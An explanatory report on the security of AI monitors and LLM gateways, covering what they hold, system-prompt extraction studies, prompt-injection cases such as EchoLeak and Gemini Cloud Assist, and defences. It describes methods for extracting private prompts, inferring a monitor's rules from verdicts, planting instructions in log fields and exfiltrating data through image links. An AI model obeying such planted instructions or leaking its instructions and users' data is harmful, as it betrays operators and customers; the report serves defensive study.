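# Security of AI monitors and gateways that hold private prompts, logs or credentials

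## What AI monitors and gateways do, and what they hold

An organisation that builds a product on an AI model often places other software between the product and the model. This software controls spending, keeps records and blocks requests or answers that break the organisation's rules. To do this, it has to read the conversations and hold the API keys used to access the model. An attacker who breaks into or manipulates it may therefore gain more than by attacking the model, such as weeks of customers' messages or the credentials used by every application the organisation runs.

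The *primary model* is the AI model that does the user's task, such as answering a question or writing code. A *monitor* is an AI model that reads another model's inputs, outputs or logs and returns a verdict, a score or a summary. A *gateway*, also known as a router or proxy, is software that relays requests between applications and AI models or tools, and it may run monitors of its own. Both kinds of model usually work from a *private prompt*, meaning standing instructions that outsiders are not supposed to read; a monitor's list of rules is one. The *log*, or trace, is the stored record of prompts, replies and tool calls. (In a tool call, a model asks another program to do something for it, such as looking up an order.)

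A *credential* is a secret that a system accepts as proof that its holder may do something. Gateways handle two main kinds. The gateway uses a *provider key* to call a model company's service, and the company bills the key's owner. A *virtual key* is a substitute that the gateway issues to one application or team, so the application never handles the provider key. A *trust boundary* is a place where data passes from one party's control into another's, or between two parts of a system that their owner trusts to different degrees. Encryption protects data while it crosses such a boundary, but somebody on the other side has to decrypt it.

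For example, a company might have a support assistant that handles 50,000 conversations a day about orders and refunds. The company runs its own gateway, which holds one provider key for each of three model companies. It has issued 40 virtual keys, one to the assistant and the rest to other applications and teams. A monitor checks the assistant's conversations against a private list of rules, such as the signs of a fraudulent refund claim. The log keeps everything for 30 days, which comes to 1.5 million conversations.

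### One request, step by step

When a customer asks why a refund has not arrived, the support application sends the model the question along with the assistant's private prompt and everything both sides have already written. It has to resend the history because most language models keep no memory between calls (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*). Anyone who reads a single request late in a conversation can therefore see the whole conversation up to that point.

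The application sends this bundle to the gateway with its virtual key. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, normally encrypts the connection, so someone watching the network can see only the size, timing and addresses of the traffic. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies can run on their own servers, encrypts its connections to model companies by default, but the operator has to install a certificate to encrypt the connection from the application. If the operator doesn't install one and nothing else encrypts that connection, anyone with access to the company's internal network can read the message and copy the virtual key.

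A gateway decrypts the traffic that passes through it. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes, it terminates the application's TLS session and opens a separate one to the model company. Between the two sessions, the gateway holds the full exchange in plain text, including the prompt, the reply, the inputs and outputs of every tool, and any password a user pasted in. Such proxies are designed to work this way, so this applies to well-run gateways as well as careless ones.

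The gateway then checks the virtual key. According to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, it looks for the key in a fast cache, then in its database if the key isn't there. It also confirms that the key is within its budget and applies rate limits for the key, the user, the team and the whole server. Intel documents a deployment of the same software in which an invalid key ends the request with an error. If the key is valid, that deployment searches a cache of earlier answers and returns any match without calling a model. LiteLLM keeps cached prompts and replies unencrypted, so anyone who can read the cache can read customers' messages, even if the operator has turned logging off.

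Operators also call the monitor a guardrail. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* can run it before the call to the primary model, alongside the call, or after the reply. At each point, the gateway can send the monitor the text, any images, the tool definitions, the tool calls and the caller's identity. It can also send the messages with their roles marked, so the monitor can tell the company's standing instructions from the customer's words. A monitor that gets these messages receives the assistant's private prompt as well as its own.

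The monitor's timing determines what it can prevent. Before the call, it can block the request or mask parts of it, but this adds a delay. Alongside the call, it can still block, but its edits may come too late because the request may already have been sent to the model company. After the reply, much depends on whether the application streams the answer to the customer piece by piece. By default, LiteLLM runs a custom check on a streamed reply only after the customer has received all of it, so the check can record a leak but not stop it. Several of LiteLLM's built-in checks instead hold the reply back until it passes.

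The monitor may also run on another company's machines. LiteLLM's *HiddenLayer Guardrails* describes how the gateway can send a request to a check by HiddenLayer, a security company, while calling the primary model. If HiddenLayer hosts that check, another organisation holds the customer's words in plain text.

The gateway now picks an account with a model company, attaches that account's provider key and forwards the request. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database with an encryption key that it derives from a secret in the gateway's settings, so a thief who copies only the database cannot use the provider keys. But the gateway must decrypt a provider key to use it, and an intruder who controls the running gateway can decrypt it too.

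The machine also holds credentials other than the provider keys. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* describes a master key, which an administrator uses to create the virtual keys, and a database address that contains a password. LiteLLM notes that no list of permitted models restricts the master key, although some other checks still apply to it. A virtual key whose owner is an administrator can also create and change other keys, unless someone has limited what it may call. One of the support company's 40 virtual keys might well be able to do this without anyone having planned it.

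The model company decrypts the request and runs its model on the text, and the reply returns through the gateway to the application. If the call fails, the gateway may retry it or, if the operator has configured a fallback, send the request to a different model, which can belong to a different company. After repeated failures, all three companies whose keys the gateway holds could have handled one customer's refund question in plain text.

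The last step happens after the customer has the answer. LiteLLM writes its records in the background, and LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification* lists what one of them can contain:

- the messages and the reply
- the requester's network address and the email address of the virtual key's owner
- a hash of the virtual key (a fingerprint that identifies the key without revealing it)
- the arguments of tool calls and, in some configurations, their results
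- what the gateway sent to each monitor and what came back

Credentials don't belong in that list, but a bug that LiteLLM disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) could write them there in plain text.

How much of a conversation is logged depends largely on default settings, which vary by product. LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs* states that its log omits the text of prompts and replies unless the operator opts in. Cloudflare, which runs a gateway as a service on its own network, turns on logs by default for each gateway, and these include the text. Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (March 2026) introduced a setting that lets customers keep a request's token counts, costs and timings but discard its content.

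The support company has opted in because its staff want to read conversations that went wrong. It also chose its 30-day limit, since LiteLLM deletes old records only if the operator has set a retention period. By default, the software masks strings in the stored text that look like known kinds of secret token, but it leaves a customer's name, address and complaint readable.

Gateways often send copies of their records to other services. LiteLLM's *Logging* lists more than ten possible destinations, including monitoring services such as Datadog and storage buckets at the large cloud companies. The switch that keeps text out of the gateway's own log does not affect what is sent to these destinations. A single request may therefore leave the customer's words in plain text at the gateway, at one or more model companies, with a monitoring vendor and in several stores that different groups of employees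 can search.

### Kinds of monitor and gateway

Some monitors classify messages, giving each one a label from a short list. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes one such model, Llama Guard 3 8B, as checking both users' prompts and models' replies for harmful content. Other monitors write summaries, such as one the support company might use to read the day's log each night and report the most common complaints to the staff.

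A label from a short list can reveal very little information, whereas a summary can reproduce a customer's address, or a line of the private rules, word for word. A monitor that summarizes the log also processes many people's conversations at once, so text written by one customer sits next to the private details of others, which doesn't happen when a classifier judges one exchange at a time.

A classifier may return more than a label. The sample code in LiteLLM's guide copies a checking service's reason for blocking a request into the error message returned to the caller. If a model with private rules wrote that reason and the application displays the error, the customer can read a paraphrase of the rule.

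Gateways divide in a similar way. One that only relays messages treats them as data to forward and count, and does not interpret their wording as instructions. It can still have ordinary software flaws, and even a relay acts on content to some extent. For example, LiteLLM downloads an image itself when a request contains the image's web address and the model company does not accept addresses. A gateway that also runs models, as Cloudflare's does when it runs Llama Guard, has the same exposure, and an attacker can also try prompt injection, which means placing text in the material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

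### Where an attacker can stand

An outsider can approach this system from six positions, each with its own view of the traffic.

| Position | What the attacker starts with | In the support company's case |
|---|---|---|
| User of the application | Their own messages, the replies, error messages and delays | A customer who questions the assistant about its instructions |
| Author of text that a model will read | Control over some words, often with no sight of the result | A seller who hides an instruction in a product description |
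| Another customer on shared hardware | Their own requests, and how long each one takes | Anyone with an account at the same model company |
| Network observer | Encrypted traffic, with its sizes, timing and addresses | Someone who controls a link between the gateway and a model company |
| Supplier of the software | Code that runs inside the gateway or the monitor | The maintainer of a library that the gateway loads, or a thief with the maintainer's password |
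| Operator of a gateway in the path | Every request and reply in plain text | A reseller, if the company sent its traffic through one |

The first two positions require no break-in. A support assistant is meant to take messages from strangers, and it is useful partly because it reads documents that strangers wrote.

A network observer holds less than the others but can still learn some details of the traffic. Xie and colleagues propose a gateway that handles plain text only inside an enclave, a part of the processor that the machine's operator cannot read. They report that the operator could still learn details such as the length of each request and reply, the timing, the rhythm at which a streamed answer arrives, and the name and address of the server that receives the request. A network observer can see much of this too.

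The supplier and the operator can see the most, and a company can exclude the operator more easily than the supplier. The support company removes the outside operator by running its own gateway, but it still runs code that other people wrote, which has the gateway's access to all three provider keys. If it used a commercial gateway, it would have little way to check on the operator. Lin and colleagues describe such gateways as black boxes to their clients, and Xie and colleagues add that an application cannot tell from outside whether a gateway returned the model company's exact reply or a substitute.

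Attackers can also gain more access than they started with. A customer who finds a flaw in how the gateway checks keys may be able to see what the operator sees, and anyone with a stolen master key can act as an administrator from any machine that can reach the gateway.

### Disclosure and two other harms

Disclosure means that an outsider learns something the system holds, whether word for word or by inference. It happens when a stranger copies the log, or when a customer correctly infers a private rule from the pattern of refusals.

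Altered traffic is a different harm, in which somebody changes what the model receives or what the user gets back. Lin and colleagues looked for it by auditing ten commercial gateways. They sent test questions whose answers distinguish one model from another, held 25-turn conversations to see whether early details survived, and compared bills with their own token counts. They found that some gateways silently swapped the advertised model for another, lost earlier context or departed from their published prices. The method can detect a discrepancy but not establish its cause, because it uses only what an ordinary client can observe. If a gateway dropped part of the support company's conversation history, the assistant would ask twice for the same order number, even though no secret had leaked.

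Altered traffic can be far more serious when the model controls tools. Xie and colleagues explain that a malicious gateway can rewrite one command in a reply to a programmer's AI assistant, and the programmer's computer will then run the attacker's code. That code can read whatever the programmer can, so the alteration may also lead to disclosure.

The third harm is stolen computing time. A thief with one of the provider keys can send their own requests at the support company's expense, without reading any customer's conversation. A thief who copies the log takes 1.5 million conversations, and this theft is harder to notice because it adds nothing to the bill. The company can stop the spending by revoking the stolen key, but it can't recall conversations that someone has already copied.

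## Private prompts: whether a monitor's instructions can be kept secret

The support company's monitor checks refund claims against a private list of fraud signs. A fraudster who knew the signs could write a claim that shows none of them, so the company has good reason to keep the list secret. The company would also rather not publish the assistant's instructions, mainly because a competitor could copy them.

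An outsider can learn a private prompt by asking the model for it, by reconstructing it from ordinary replies, or by inferring its rules from what the model allows and refuses. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts a reconstruction as a leak even if it matches the prompt only in meaning and takes several messages. This broad definition suits monitors because a fraudster only needs to know what a rule catches.

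### Asking the model for its prompt

Asking a model to reveal its private instructions can work because the model receives the company's instructions and the customer's words as one stream of text. Labels mark which is which, but nothing in the model's architecture keeps the two apart. The model has to learn in training to put the company's instructions first. If that training fails, the model treats a customer's request to repeat those instructions as another instruction to follow.

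Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured how often 11 models of the time could be made to reveal their prompts. They used prompts they already knew so that they could check the results. Some were role descriptions of the kind a company might write, while others were users' opening messages to ChatGPT or exercises that a language model had written. For each prompt, they sent up to 105 differently worded requests. They counted an extraction as successful if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) in the right order.

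By this measure, the attacks recovered 86% of GPT-4's prompts, and the averages for the other models ranged from 68% to 95%. Attacking one prompt on GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

A model asked for its instructions may make them up, and an attacker normally has no original to check the answer against. The researchers therefore trained a small model to compare the answers to different requests, reasoning that a model is unlikely to invent the same instructions twice. On five of six models, more than 90% of the answers the small model classified as genuine were genuine.

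None of those prompts included an instruction to keep the prompt secret. Microsoft's Bing Chat did have such an instruction, and probably an output filter too, but the researchers still obtained a consistent version of its prompt by having it answer in another language.

### Reconstructing the prompt from ordinary replies

In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) inferred a model's prompt from its answers to harmless questions, without asking for the prompt itself. They asked the model four questions, such as what it could help with, and each called for 16 short items. They then passed the resulting 64 items to a second model, which they had trained to write the prompt most likely to have produced a given set of replies.

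The training data consisted of 25,000 prompts, which GPT-3.5 wrote from the names and descriptions of real applications, and replies to the four questions under each prompt. The model has 222 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and training took four hours on one graphics card.

On new prompts of the same synthetic kind, the reconstructions scored 98.1 out of 100 for similarity of meaning and 36.8 for overlap of wording. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for custom chatbots, the scores were 89.9 and 6.4. GPT-4o judged that 19 of those 29 reconstructions would probably produce replies similar to the original's, so an imitator could often have copied a chatbot's behavior without the exact text of its prompt.

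A filter that looks for suspicious requests has nothing to catch here, because any customer might ask the same four questions.

### Inferring the rules from refusals

Even if a company blocks every request for its prompt, each refund claim it approves or rejects reveals something about its rules. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a list of risks for software developers, says in its entry *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that attackers will almost certainly work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the application and watching the results. OWASP gives no measurement, but the claim is plausible for a simple rule. Suppose the monitor flags any claim above a hidden amount between $0 and $1,000. An attacker can choose each claim to halve the remaining range, so ten claims would narrow it to about a dollar.

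Real fraud rules usually combine several signs, such as the age of the account, the number of earlier claims and a recent change of address. Each additional sign increases the number of tests an attacker needs to work out the rule. Each test also requires a real order and leaves an odd-looking claim in the company's log, so this method is much slower than asking a chatbot to repeat its prompt.

### How much current models disclose

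In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms. They sent each application a set of known extraction requests ten times and concluded that 1,064 had leaked their prompts. The leak rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions against disclosure.

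The researchers confirmed some of these leaks with the developers. They counted the others only if the same content appeared in at least seven of ten attempts and two people agreed that it was a prompt. A model that invents the same instructions every time would pass that test, so the true rate may be somewhat lower. The figures also describe the models the platforms were running at the time, which may not have been the newest.

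*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports a cleaner measurement. It covers the 363 models, excluding duplicates, listed on 6 October 2026 by OpenRouter, a commercial gateway that offers many models through one account. Each model received a short prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, directed by a researcher, then tried to talk each model into printing the code. Only an exact copy counted as a leak.

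The agent obtained the code from 296 models and failed to get it from 50. Another 17 were unavailable or did not accept text. Most of the successes came from a few ready-made requests, typically for a translated or reworded version of the instructions. A later round of about 2,700 conversations with the 50 remaining models produced only one more success.

The models that did not reveal the code include the newest from the large American companies, among them Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 all revealed it. Age doesn't fully explain the difference, since GPT-5 is older than GPT-5.4 and did not reveal the code. Serpa and colleagues did not repeat each attempt a fixed number of times, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

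The small models, further down the list, did badly, which matters to operators choosing a monitor. A monitor has to read every message, so a small, cheap model is attractive. One of the small models, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, revealed the code, although OpenAI designed it to judge content against a policy that the operator supplies.

Holding out is also weaker evidence of secrecy than it may seem. The prompt told each model to protect only the code, so a model that explained the rest of its instructions would still count as a holdout. One of the 50, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, withstood direct requests but varied its refusals in a way that might let an attacker infer the code by testing guesses. Serpa and colleagues observed this in a single model and did not study it systematically.

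*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% success against 41 commercial models in January 2026, using an AI agent that learned which kinds of request worked on each model. But "success" meant that the answers to different requests agreed with one another.

The researchers graded only 2% of the results as verbatim and 29% as containing detailed rules. The remaining 68% contained just the model's name and some general principles, such as being helpful and harmless. A model could produce those from its training without a private prompt, so the 100% figure is a poor measure of how many secrets leaked.

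The extraction results are more convincing when there is an original to compare them with. xAI has published its prompt for Grok, and the extracted version scored 0.89 for similarity of meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical.

### The argument that prompts are not secrets

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito concluded in 2023 that "prompts are not secrets", and many security writers have since treated this as a design rule. The argument is that a model's replies depend on its prompt, that enough replies will reveal whatever they depend on, and that no known defence prevents this for a model that returns text. An operator should therefore design the system as if the prompt were public.

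Any one reply depends on only part of the prompt. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a prompt that tells the model to play a historian, and to become a technologist if the user types a certain code word. Their method would recover the historian role but miss the technologist role, because ordinary questions never trigger it. Many of a monitor's rules are also conditional. For example, a rule about claims that follow a change of delivery address has no effect on conversations where the address stayed the same.

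The second premise is doubtful because of the word "enough". Sixty-four short items were enough to reveal the gist of a chatbot's prompt, but a monitor that returns only "allow" or "block" reveals far less each time (the section on output filtering calculates how much). A customer's message might get such a monitor to write out its rules, but the customer never sees them if the gateway discards everything except the verdict. The attacker must then test claims one by one, which is slow, and may run out of accounts or get caught before finishing.

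An operator can lose this advantage without noticing if error messages include the monitor's reasons, as they do in LiteLLM's sample code. The monitor is then open to much the same attacks as a chatbot.

### Defences that rewrite or shield the prompt

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to reveal its prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four leading models of early 2026, using prompts they knew. With no defence, the extracted text scored an average of 0.719 for similarity to the original. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average to 0.676, though the score for Claude Opus 4.5 rose slightly. A prompt that described the known kinds of attack and how to handle each lowered the average to 0.587.

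It's hard to tell from a score of 0.587 how useful a text would be to a fraudster, because the text could lack the one rule they want or contain only that rule.

Yang and colleagues compared seven published defences on three small open models. They used 50 realistic prompts, attacked each model with 200 extraction requests, and asked about 5,000 ordinary questions to see whether the application still worked. A language model graded the results from 1 to 10.

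| Defence | How it works | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of added wording | Extra text in the prompt, such as a decoy | 5.3 to 7.1 | 6.0 to 7.6 |
| PromptKeeper | Detects and suppresses replies that look statistically like a leak | 2.5 to 5.9 | 4.0 to 5.6 |
| PromptObfuscation (two models only) | Replaces the prompt's text with learned numbers | 1.1 | 4.3 to 5.3 |
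| SysVec | Replaces the prompt's text with learned numbers | 1.1 to 2.0 | 4.0 to 4.4 |

PromptKeeper lost usefulness because harmless replies to open-ended questions vary a great deal, and it misclassified many of them as leaks. A cruder filter in the 2023 experiments blocked any reply that shared five words in a row with the prompt, which completely stopped the original attack on GPT-4. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito then told models to disguise their output. The filter still protected the weakest model they tried, because it couldn't follow the instruction, but Llama-2-chat-70B leaked between 68% and 80% of its prompts.

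The two defences at the bottom of the table replace the prompt's text with numbers. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, and these methods search for numbers that make the model behave as it would with the original prompt. The numbers don't correspond to any words, so the model has no prompt text to repeat.

The search works from a limited set of example conversations, so the new version may not reproduce behaviour that the examples never showed. This is a serious drawback for a monitor, because a rule about a rare sign of fraud, which ordinary questions would never expose, is also the rule most likely to be lost.

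Yang and colleagues also looked for the reason that added wording fails. When a model writes each token, it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, that governs how much it influences the next word. They measured how the attention divides between the instruction not to disclose and the attacker's request:

share = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

A_def is the average attention on the defensive instruction's tokens, and A_adv is the average on the request's tokens. When an attack succeeded, the share tended to be lower, often from the first token of the reply. The request's tokens match what the model is about to write slightly better than the instruction's tokens do. The model converts these match scores into weights with an exponential function, so a small difference in scores becomes a large difference in weights.

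Their own defence, AREA, keeps the prompt's text and adds a short run of learned numbers just after the defensive instruction, to draw the model's attention back to that instruction. They report that it leaks about as little as the two strongest methods in the table while improving usefulness by over 33% on average. Installing it requires feeding numbers directly into the model. The support company could do this with a monitor on its own machines, but not with a primary model that it rents and can only send text to.

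The premise that no defence works has held up in these tests, in that none has stopped leakage while leaving a text-writing model as useful as before. The best evidence against it is the 50 models that kept their code secret. Their resistance to leakage is built in, so a company that rents one of these models gets it without doing anything, but could lose it when the gateway falls back to a different model after an error.

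### What an operator loses when a prompt leaks

The advice to treat the prompt as public costs almost nothing for some contents and a great deal for others.

Credentials are the easiest secrets to keep out of a prompt, because ordinary software can attach them when the model calls a tool. Yet Yang and colleagues found access secrets in 1.6% of the leaked prompts, or about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had written the key to a mapping service into the prompt. A single leak reveals the whole key, ready to use. Reconstructing the prompt from ordinary replies poses little danger, because a paraphrase of a key is useless, but direct requests are a real risk. The random code in Serpa and colleagues' test, for example, is very much like a key.

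Every prompt that Yang and colleagues recovered contained some business wording, meaning the instructions that set the assistant's tone and tasks. An approximate copy is good enough for a competitor, who may be able to make one from the replies alone. But the loss is commercial and puts nobody's account or money at risk, so most companies could probably tolerate it.

Detection rules are harder. Only 0.8% of the leaked prompts revealed internal defences of this kind, but these rules are the main content of a monitor's prompt. How useful a paraphrase is depends on the rule. "Flag a second claim within 30 days" keeps its meaning when reworded, but a paraphrase that says "flag large claims" omits the threshold.

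OWASP says that a prompt is neither a secret nor a security control, and that when one leaks, the leak is not the underlying fault. Its example is a bank chatbot whose prompt contains a daily limit of $5,000. The limit doesn't need to be secret if the payment system enforces it, but if only the chatbot does, a customer can exceed it by persuading the chatbot to allow it.

This resembles an argument the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs made in 1883, that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured everything except the key. A key is short and easy to replace, so an army can lose the machine and still keep its messages secret.

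Fraud signs fit this scheme less well. They have no separate key, and the list is what the fraudster wants. The company also can't turn each sign into a fixed limit, because honest customers also move house and make two claims in a month. OWASP recommends an independent system to check a model's output, but if that system is another language model with private rules, the company has only moved the secret. The rules may well be safer there, because outsiders see less of what a monitor writes, but they can still leak.

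Secrecy is therefore reasonable as one layer among several. Hiding the list forces a fraudster to experiment, and experiments take time and leave traces. The company also needs protections that work even when the fraudster has read every rule, such as a cap on automatic refunds and a person who reviews the large ones. Kerckhoffs's principle is a good test of those protections, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the list.

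Changing the rules every week can also help, depending on how the attacker learns them. It helps little if the monitor displays its reasons, because an attacker who extracted the old list with one message can extract the new one just as fast. But if the monitor returns only a verdict, an attacker who needs three weeks of test claims to work out the rules would never catch up. This only works if the company changes which signs the monitor looks for. If it only lowers the refund threshold from $200 to $180, most of what the attacker learned last week is still true.

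## Instructions hidden in the material a monitor reads

The support company's customers can't open a chat with its monitor, but the monitor reads what they write to the assistant. A customer can therefore hide an instruction to the monitor in an ordinary refund claim, which is a form of prompt injection. The company could stop its assistant from reading documents that strangers wrote, and the assistant would still be able to answer many questions. It can't protect the monitor this way, because the monitor would have nothing to check if it didn't read strangers' words.

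Hidden instructions can be in text that doesn't look like a message. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that outsiders control many of the log fields that AI assistants read for security teams. Two examples are the web address a visitor requests and the name the visitor's browser reports, which any program can set to any text. Websites commonly log both, so a stranger can leave text there without an account or a password.

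### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that somebody tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The term dates from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

A compiler at Tymshare kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so it overwrote the records.

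Hardy argues that the code was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. A check for the billing file's name would have protected only that file, and the directory held other sensitive ones. The underlying fault was that the compiler acted with two sets of permissions, its user's and its own, and had no way to specify which set to use for each file.

The support company's monitor is in a similar position. The company gave it the fraud rules, and it reads refund claims that customers submit. If a claim tells the monitor to quote the rules in its explanation and it complies, the customer has used the monitor's access to read something they had no right to see. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) draws a related distinction for AI agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. A valid credential may let an agent into a system, but it doesn't establish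 which actions the agent may take there.

Hardy's remedy was a *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Each user would give the compiler a capability for their own output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not get the compiler to write to it. This works for a compiler because it receives the file name in a marked place. A monitor receives the rules and the claim as one stream of text, and the confusion arises inside the model, where the company cannot fix it by correcting a line of code. The company can still follow Hardy by giving the monitor only what the current task needs, which the section on isolation discusses.

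### Four conditions for disclosure

Planted text leads to disclosure only if four conditions hold at once. The table applies them to the monitor that summarizes the support company's log each night.

| Condition | In the nightly summary | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads text that outsiders wrote | Every conversation contains a customer's words | Give it only fields that outsiders can't fill, such as refund totals |
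| It does not reliably separate data from instructions | It may obey a sentence in a complaint | Use a model that never obeys the text it examines |
| Its context (the text it has in front of it) holds something private | Other customers' names and addresses | Process one conversation at a time, with no private rules |
| Its output, or an action it can take, reaches a place the attacker can observe | The staff's screen may load an image from an address in the summary | Show plain text only, and block outgoing requests |

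This attack depends on four conditions, and removing any one of them blocks it. Outsiders' text must reach the monitor, and the model must obey an instruction in that text. The monitor must also have private material in its context or be able to look it up, or the attacker can recover only their own words. Finally, something the monitor writes or does must reach the attacker. Otherwise the monitor may copy out a customer's address, but no outsider will see it.

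An operator will find it hard to remove the last condition completely, because people can observe a monitor's output indirectly. A customer who learns only whether a refund arrived has observed the monitor's verdict, and a planted instruction could make that verdict depend on private information. Planted text can also do harm without disclosing anything. For instance, it might cause the monitor to approve a fraudulent claim, and keeping secrets out of the context wouldn't prevent that.

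### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known rules for AI agents cover much of the same ground. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one system. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", counts even a clickable link as a way to communicate, since its address can contain stolen data.

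Meta, the owner of Facebook, drew on this warning for its own rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and allows an agent at most two of them in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must have a person approve its actions, or some other reliable check.

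Neither rule lists the model's failure to separate data from instructions as a condition, because both assume it. Meta intends its rule to apply until research allows models to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Listing the failure separately is still useful, because many vendors claim their security products remove it.

Willison's rule addresses data theft, while Meta's also covers an agent that deletes records or freezes accounts without revealing anything, because its third property includes changes of state. Meta also lets an agent change which of the properties it has partway through a session. For example, an agent may browse the web and later open internal systems if it first permanently gives up outside communication. Text from strangers may still be in its context when it opens those systems, so the private data is protected from theft only by the agent's inability to send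 anything out.

A monitor has to read untrusted text, so under either rule it must give up either access to private data or outside communication. Having people approve each verdict instead is unrealistic at the support company's scale. At one minute per conversation, checking 50,000 verdicts a day would take about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Meta also warns that people approve warnings without reading them, and that its rule does not prevent false statements in an agent's answer. The second limit is important for monitors because other people and programs rely on their answers.

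### Gemini Cloud Assist

Google's Gemini Cloud Assist can explain log entries to Google Cloud customers. The security company Tenable found that it read raw entries, including text that outsiders had supplied. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes this flaw and two others in Google's Gemini products. The title refers to these three flaws, not to Willison's three ingredients.

To test it, Tenable set up a mock victim with a small public program on Google's servers. It sent the program a web request with an instruction in the field that identifies the browser, and Google's logging service stored the text. A researcher acting as an employee then asked Cloud Assist about the log entry. The summary included the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page, which imitates a real one to steal passwords. The employee could have seen the planted instruction only by opening a section of extra details.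 An ordinary question about recent activity could also have led the assistant to the entry.

The demonstration put the employee's password at risk. Tenable says an attacker should also have been able to make Cloud Assist look up the company's public-facing systems, or mistakes in its access permissions, and write the results into a link. Cloud Assist had permission to run such searches, but Tenable did not demonstrate this theft. The attacker needed no account and could have sent the same text to every public service on Google's cloud.

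Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw as medium. Tenable reported it on 19 December 2024, and Google declared it fixed on 5 March 2025. The fix was to stop showing clickable links in log summaries. Tenable does not say whether anyone abused the flaw.

This limits what can reach the attacker, but the assistant still has to read text written by strangers. An instruction planted in that text might make it tell an employee that a suspicious entry is harmless.

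Even with links removed from the screen, a model can also leak data through its tools. Google had already restricted links and images in Gemini's answers, so Tenable exploited another of the three flaws by having Gemini's browsing tool request a page whose address contained a mock user's private information. The information reached Tenable's server without appearing in the answer. Google has since blocked this route as well.

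### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Like the support company's nightly summarizer, it reads text from strangers alongside private data, though it isn't a monitor. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, showed that an outsider could extract private data from Copilot by sending one email, a flaw they called EchoLeak.

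The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question on a related subject. Copilot then retrieved the email from the employee's mailbox along with the company's own documents. The email contained instructions to find the most sensitive information in the model's context and put it into the address of an image in the model's answer. The image loaded automatically on the employee's screen, and the request for it contained the information.

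Microsoft had protections at several points on this path. A detector was supposed to block emails with planted instructions. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the researchers evaded it by writing the email as if to its human recipient and never mentioning AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in certain ways. Copilot's page loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request.

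Anything in Copilot's context was at risk, including the conversation so far and any email or file it had retrieved. Ravia compares the model to a high-privilege program that a low-privilege program uses to reach protected data. This is the confused deputy problem that Hardy described.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and customers didn't have to do anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) adds that the patches reportedly included an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings, though Copilot may then miss information that the employee wanted.

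*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. These scores reflect what an attacker could have done. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers.

The same work describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's computers and network might have kept no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and no campaign against real users is publicly known. For flaws like this, a customer's failure to find signs of theft is only weak evidence that none occurred, and the provider's records are better evidence.

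Willison lists 14 earlier cases of such flaws, from April 2023 to February 2025, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the path through which the data left. However, another path may remain. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that leaked data only if the user clicked a link. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024, but six months later Aim Labs had a working version of EchoLeak, which required no click.

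### Assistants that read security records in 2026

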